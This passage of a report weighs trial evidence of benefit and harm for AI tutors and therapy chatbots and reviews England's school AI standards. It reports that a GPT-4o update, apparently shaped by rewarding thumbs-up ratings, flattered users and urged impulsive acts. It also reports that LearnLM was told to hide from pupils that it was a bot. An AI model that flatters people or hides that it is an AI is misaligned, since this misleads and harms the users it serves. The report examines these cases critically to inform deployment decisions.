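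Finding no harmful drafts among 3,617 gives an upper limit of about 83 per 100,000 messages, but that limit is optimistic. The review would have missed any harmful message that a tutor had approved. Messages in the same chat are not independent, and a chat about a set maths question gives an AI few chances to write anything dangerous.

The evidence of benefit is uncertain too. The 5.5-point lead over human tutors on later topics has a 95% interval from −1.4 to 12.4 points. The lead over pre-written hints is clearer, at about 10 points (95% interval 4.6 to 15.4).

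Both the learning and the safety results apply to LearnLM with a teacher checking every message. Removing the teacher would let through a few factual errors, as well as the badly paced messages, which made up about one draft in nine. If those messages led pupils to give up, the benefit would shrink. Supervision may therefore have contributed more to learning than to safety in this trial.

LearnLM's instructions also told it to use a human name and not to let pupils know it was a bot, though the consent process had explained that tutors might use AI. Under England's revised standards for AI products in schools, the Department for Education's *Generative AI* (2026), products should not mislead users or suggest that they are people. A tutor that met those standards would have to behave differently, and the trial can't show whether pupils would learn as much from it. A deployer should check that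 the evidence of benefit and the evidence of safety come from the same version of the product.

### A ChatGPT update that users liked

A product can do well in user tests because of the same behaviour that makes it unsafe. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, that made it sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the model flattered people and also endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

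Before the launch, OpenAI gave the new version to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly covered direct harm by malicious users, and none of the pre-launch tests measured sycophancy. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI went ahead because of the positive user results, which it now says was "the wrong call".

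OpenAI thinks one cause may have been a change to the model's training that rewarded replies users had marked with a thumbs-up. People often approve of replies that agree with them, so user approval may have helped cause the problem. User approval also failed to reveal the problem in testing.

OpenAI had little evidence of either benefit or harm, though this may look like a case in which evidence of benefit outweighed evidence of harm. Thumbs-up ratings and usage measure satisfaction rather than benefit. If OpenAI had followed users for several weeks and measured their wellbeing, or whether they regretted decisions they had discussed with ChatGPT, the results might have supported the testers' concerns.

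OpenAI has since committed to blocking launches over problems such as deception and unreliability, even when user tests look good and the evidence of a problem is only qualitative. This policy is sensible for updates because users lose little from a delay when they can keep the previous version, while a mistake can affect a great many people. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* puts ChatGPT's users at 500 million a week, so an update that seriously harmed one user in a million each week would harm 500 people in that time.

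### Adverse events in trials of mental health chatbots

Trials of therapy chatbots are more likely than tutoring trials to record harm, because medical researchers routinely report adverse events. These reports need careful reading, since an adverse event is anything bad that happens to a participant, whether or not the chatbot caused it.

The best-known trial tested Therabot, a chatbot from Dartmouth College. According to C4TBH's *Randomized trial of a generative AI chatbot for mental health treatment*, symptoms of depression, anxiety and eating disorders fell significantly more among its users than in the control group. Dartmouth's *Nicholas Jacobson Recognized for Foundational Therabot Trial* (2026) reports that users' depressive symptoms fell by 51% on average. This is a before-and-after change, not a comparison with the control group.

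The 106 people assigned to Therabot sent an average of about 260 messages each. Staff intervened 15 times over safety concerns, such as suicidal thoughts, and corrected 13 inappropriate replies by Therabot. The corrections amount to roughly one per 2,000 messages, or one for every eight users. The rate per user sounds much worse, and it is the more useful one for a clinic deciding how many staff it needs.

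Yet *Breaking Barriers in Student Mental Health Care* (2026), which reports a pilot of another chatbot, says the Therabot trial noted no adverse events. Both descriptions could be accurate if "adverse event" covers only harm that happened, not harm that staff may have prevented. MedPath's *First clinical trial shows AI therapy bot effective for depression and anxiety* reports that Jacobson, one of the researchers, monitored all the messages himself, so the trial can't show what would happen without his monitoring. Michael Heinz, the trial's first author, said that no generative AI agent is ready to work fully autonomously in mental health care.

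*Increasing engagement with cognitive-behavioral therapy (CBT) using generative AI* (McFadyen, Habicht and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger trial of Limbic Care, an AI therapy app, used without a therapist. The researchers randomly gave US adults with symptoms of anxiety or depression either the app or a digital workbook with the same exercises. Over six weeks, the 322 people with the app opened their materials 2.4 times as often as the workbook group and used them for 3.8 times as long, but their anxiety and depression did not improve significantly more.

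About 37% of one group and 38% of the other reported an adverse event, and none of the events was serious. McFadyen and colleagues, whose team included staff of the company that makes the app, conclude that it "safely enhances user engagement". The evidence for "safely" is weak. The weekly survey asked about any new physical or mental health problem, so a cold could count, and ordinary illness could hide a small increase in harm from the app. The margin of error on the difference between the groups is about ±8 percentage points. With no serious events among 322 users, the upper limit on their rate is about 930 per 100,000. That limit applies only to people at lower risk, because the trial excluded anyone who reported being at risk of self-harm.

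A longer trial of 400 pregnant women and new parents from US ethnic minorities compared a maternal health chatbot with monthly children's books. *Generative AI Chatbot Shows No Postpartum Mental Health Benefit* (Gallagher, 2026) reports no improvement in anxiety or depression after a year. *AI Chatbots Fail to Lower Maternal Mental Distress* (Yesil, 2026) gives the difference in anxiety as 0.10 points on a 21-point scale (interval −0.77 to 0.96), so the chatbot is unlikely to have reduced anxiety by even one point on average.

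That trial also produced possible signs of harm. In one secondary analysis, participants who were pregnant at the start reported more pregnancy complications if they had the chatbot, but a second method of analysis found no such link. People who used the chatbot more were also more anxious. They may have used it more because they were anxious, or using it may have made them more anxious. Neither result establishes harm, just as one positive result among many wouldn't establish a benefit, but a deployer should investigate both.

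Some results are much more encouraging. ReachMD reports a trial of 995 distressed university students in which the 336 given a conversational AI platform for 12 weeks ended with lower anxiety than those assigned to face-to-face group therapy. If that result holds up, a university that refuses to offer such a tool also harms students, especially those on a waiting list. But even if none of the 336 came to serious harm, the trial couldn't rule out a serious-harm rate of 9 in 1,000.

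### Three rules for weighing benefit against harm

One rule is that a tool must meet a fixed safety requirement, and no benefit can make up for failing it. This protects the few users who would otherwise suffer severe harm, without having agreed to it, so that everyone else could gain a little. It also helps a deployer that is keen on a tool avoid making excuses for ignoring a danger.

A safety requirement can also do harm. Suppose an AI tutor would keep 20 students a year from dropping out, but a district rejects it because it would cause an expected 0.1 serious harms a year. As a result, 20 more students drop out each year. No AI system could meet a requirement of zero risk, and neither could human tutors or therapists, because no trial can prove that a risk is zero.

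The second rule is to weigh benefits and harms together, as drug regulators do. For example, clozapine can cause a fatal loss of white blood cells, but doctors prescribe it, with blood tests, for schizophrenia that other drugs haven't helped. Unlike a gate, this rule takes into account the harm of withholding a useful tool.

Weighing benefit against serious harm means putting a price on the harm. If a district values learning at $4,000 per student per SD, as in the earlier example, a gain of 0.05 SD for 10,000 students is worth $2 million. A district that priced a serious harm at $1 million would accept a tutor that caused one every year, though few parents would agree to that. At a higher price, the district would accept fewer harms, but some students would still be harmed so that others could learn more.

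Drugs raise this problem less often, because the patient who takes the risk is usually the one who may benefit, and has agreed to it. Vaccination is a closer comparison for schools. A very small number of children have serious reactions, but nobody knows in advance who will, and the expected benefit to each child exceeds the expected harm. The same defence works for an AI tutor if its risks are spread evenly, but not if they fall mainly on students the school could identify in advance, such as those who are already depressed. For them, the expected harm may exceed a small gain in maths. To be fair, the tutor's expected benefit should therefore exceed its expected harm for each identifiable group, and a school should make different arrangements for any group where it doesn't.

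Vendors also shouldn't be able to offset a demonstrated risk with an unproven benefit. Mukundan and colleagues argue similarly that when an AI system draws conclusions about people, a benefit that depends on such a conclusion should count only to the extent that evidence supports it. For a tutor, this means using the estimate corrected for funding and chance, not the figure in the brochure.

The third rule combines the other two. It applies a gate to severe harms and weighs the rest against benefits. The gate might cover encouraging self-harm, sexual content for children, and failing to pass on a report of abuse. The rule would weigh wrong answers, frustration, wasted time, and lower unaided scores, which benefit trials can measure directly.

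This is the best rule for most schools and clinics, provided that the gate sets a maximum rate of severe harms and accounts for what people would use instead. Suppose a tutor mishandles 2% of disclosures of self-harm in tests, while the free chatbot that students already use mishandles 6%. Banning the tutor could leave students with the more dangerous chatbot. The deployer should also list the severe harms before seeing a product's results, because otherwise the vendor will have an incentive to argue that its product's failures belong on the milder list.

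No decision rule can make up for a missing measurement. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy when it launched the GPT-4o update, so requiring the update to pass safety tests would not have stopped it. Weighing benefits against safety results would have favoured the launch, because the user ratings looked good.

### What England's school standards require

England's standards are guidance for companies that supply schools and colleges, and they mostly set conditions that a product should meet before it is used. The government published them in January 2025 as "expectations" and revised them a year later. govdiff (2026), which tracks changes to government web pages, shows that the government renamed them "standards" and gave new legal requirements and emerging risks from AI as the reasons for the update.

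The revision added sections on cognitive development, emotional and social development, mental health, and manipulation. It says products for pupils should start with hints and show a full solution only after the pupil has made a genuine attempt. They should record how often pupils ask the AI to do their thinking for them and set time limits that pupils can't bypass. They should also look for signs of distress, such as a sudden increase in use at night, and alert the school's safeguarding lead when necessary. The revision also bans flattery, so a tutor that behaved like the withdrawn version of GPT-4o would not comply.

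Under the standards, suppliers shouldn't exaggerate their products' impact and should support any claims with "robust and transparent evidence". The Department for Education's *Generative AI in Education* (2025), a set of slides, lists the section with this requirement as new. But the standards don't define "robust" or require a trial, comparison group or minimum gain. A supplier that makes no claim about learning doesn't have to show that pupils learn anything.

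The closest the standards come to requiring a benefit study is a published "child-development impact plan" with outcome measures and review dates. A supplier could use the plan to design a good trial, or could measure only how often pupils ask for answers. Suppliers must test each new version for safety before releasing it, but the standards don't require them to check that pupils still learn as much.

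This gap matters because some of the safety requirements rest on assumptions about learning. Withholding answers may well stop pupils from copying, but the Turkish and US college trials described earlier give reason to doubt that it is enough to help them learn more. The rule is a reasonable precaution for homework, but following it is not evidence that a product teaches anything.

The main requirements also don't include independent checking. Teachmate (2026), whose AI platform serves teachers in 2,300 schools, published a table explaining how it meets each standard. Two of its executives had helped the department develop the standards. The table is useful, and the company may well comply, but schools are still relying on the vendor's own assessment.

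In April 2026, an education minister told Parliament that schools should assess pupils' use of AI by "evaluating the benefits and risks" (Parallel Parliament, *Primary Education*, 2026). The standards give schools a detailed list for the risks but one sentence about evidence for the benefits.

### The same scrutiny for both, and who should provide the proof

Claims that a product is safe deserve the same scrutiny as claims that it works. Much of the evidence of safety comes from the companies involved. Google and Eedi's staff audited LearnLM's drafts, and Limbic's staff helped test Limbic Care. In *Safety and User Experience* (Campellone, Flom and colleagues, 2025), Woebot Health reviewed the text from its own AI chatbot and found no safeguard failures. These companies may be right, but they have the same incentive to find no harm as to find a benefit.

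A vendor should therefore disclose which version it tested, who wrote the test prompts, and every result, including failures. It should also report how often staff intervened, because a count of completed harms leaves out those that staff prevented. The one sensible exception to full disclosure is the exact prompts that break a system, since publishing them would help people misuse it and let vendors train their products to pass the test. An independent evaluator can review those prompts, with only the results made public.

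Acting on a warning of severe harm should require less evidence than accepting a reassurance, even when both concern safety, because ignoring a true warning is usually much worse than investigating a false one. Suppose two of 900 chatbot users attempt suicide, and none of 900 people in the control group do. If the chatbot had no effect, both attempts would still fall in its group a quarter of the time, so the result is far from statistically significant, but no responsible clinic would ignore it. Staff can read the two conversations and see whether the chatbot encouraged the attempts. Transcripts are much less useful for proving a benefit, such as better learning with an AI tutor, because they can't show how the student would have done without it.

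A claim of "no difference in adverse events" needs much more support, because like any null result it may come from an imprecise study.

When the evidence about both benefit and safety is weak, most of the burden of proof should fall on the vendor, which controls the product's logs and can pay for one study that serves many deployers. The case for this is strongest when pupils have no choice about using the tool, and weaker when people already use something riskier or have no other help. For example, a clinic with a six-month waiting list also has to justify leaving patients without help while they wait.

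Mukundan and colleagues suggest that when evidence doesn't support a claim, an institution can narrow the permitted use, gather more evidence or withdraw the claim. For a tutor or therapy app, narrowing the use could mean starting with a small group and having staff check every message, as Google and Eedi did. Staff would record their corrections, and the deployer would measure the benefit against a comparison group. It could then reduce the checking in stages, testing at each stage whether users still benefit and whether more unsafe replies get through. If a deployer can't have staff check the messages even at the start, it shouldn't offer an unproven therapy app to people at risk of self-harm, though it could still try a maths tutor that hands any mention of self-harm to a person.
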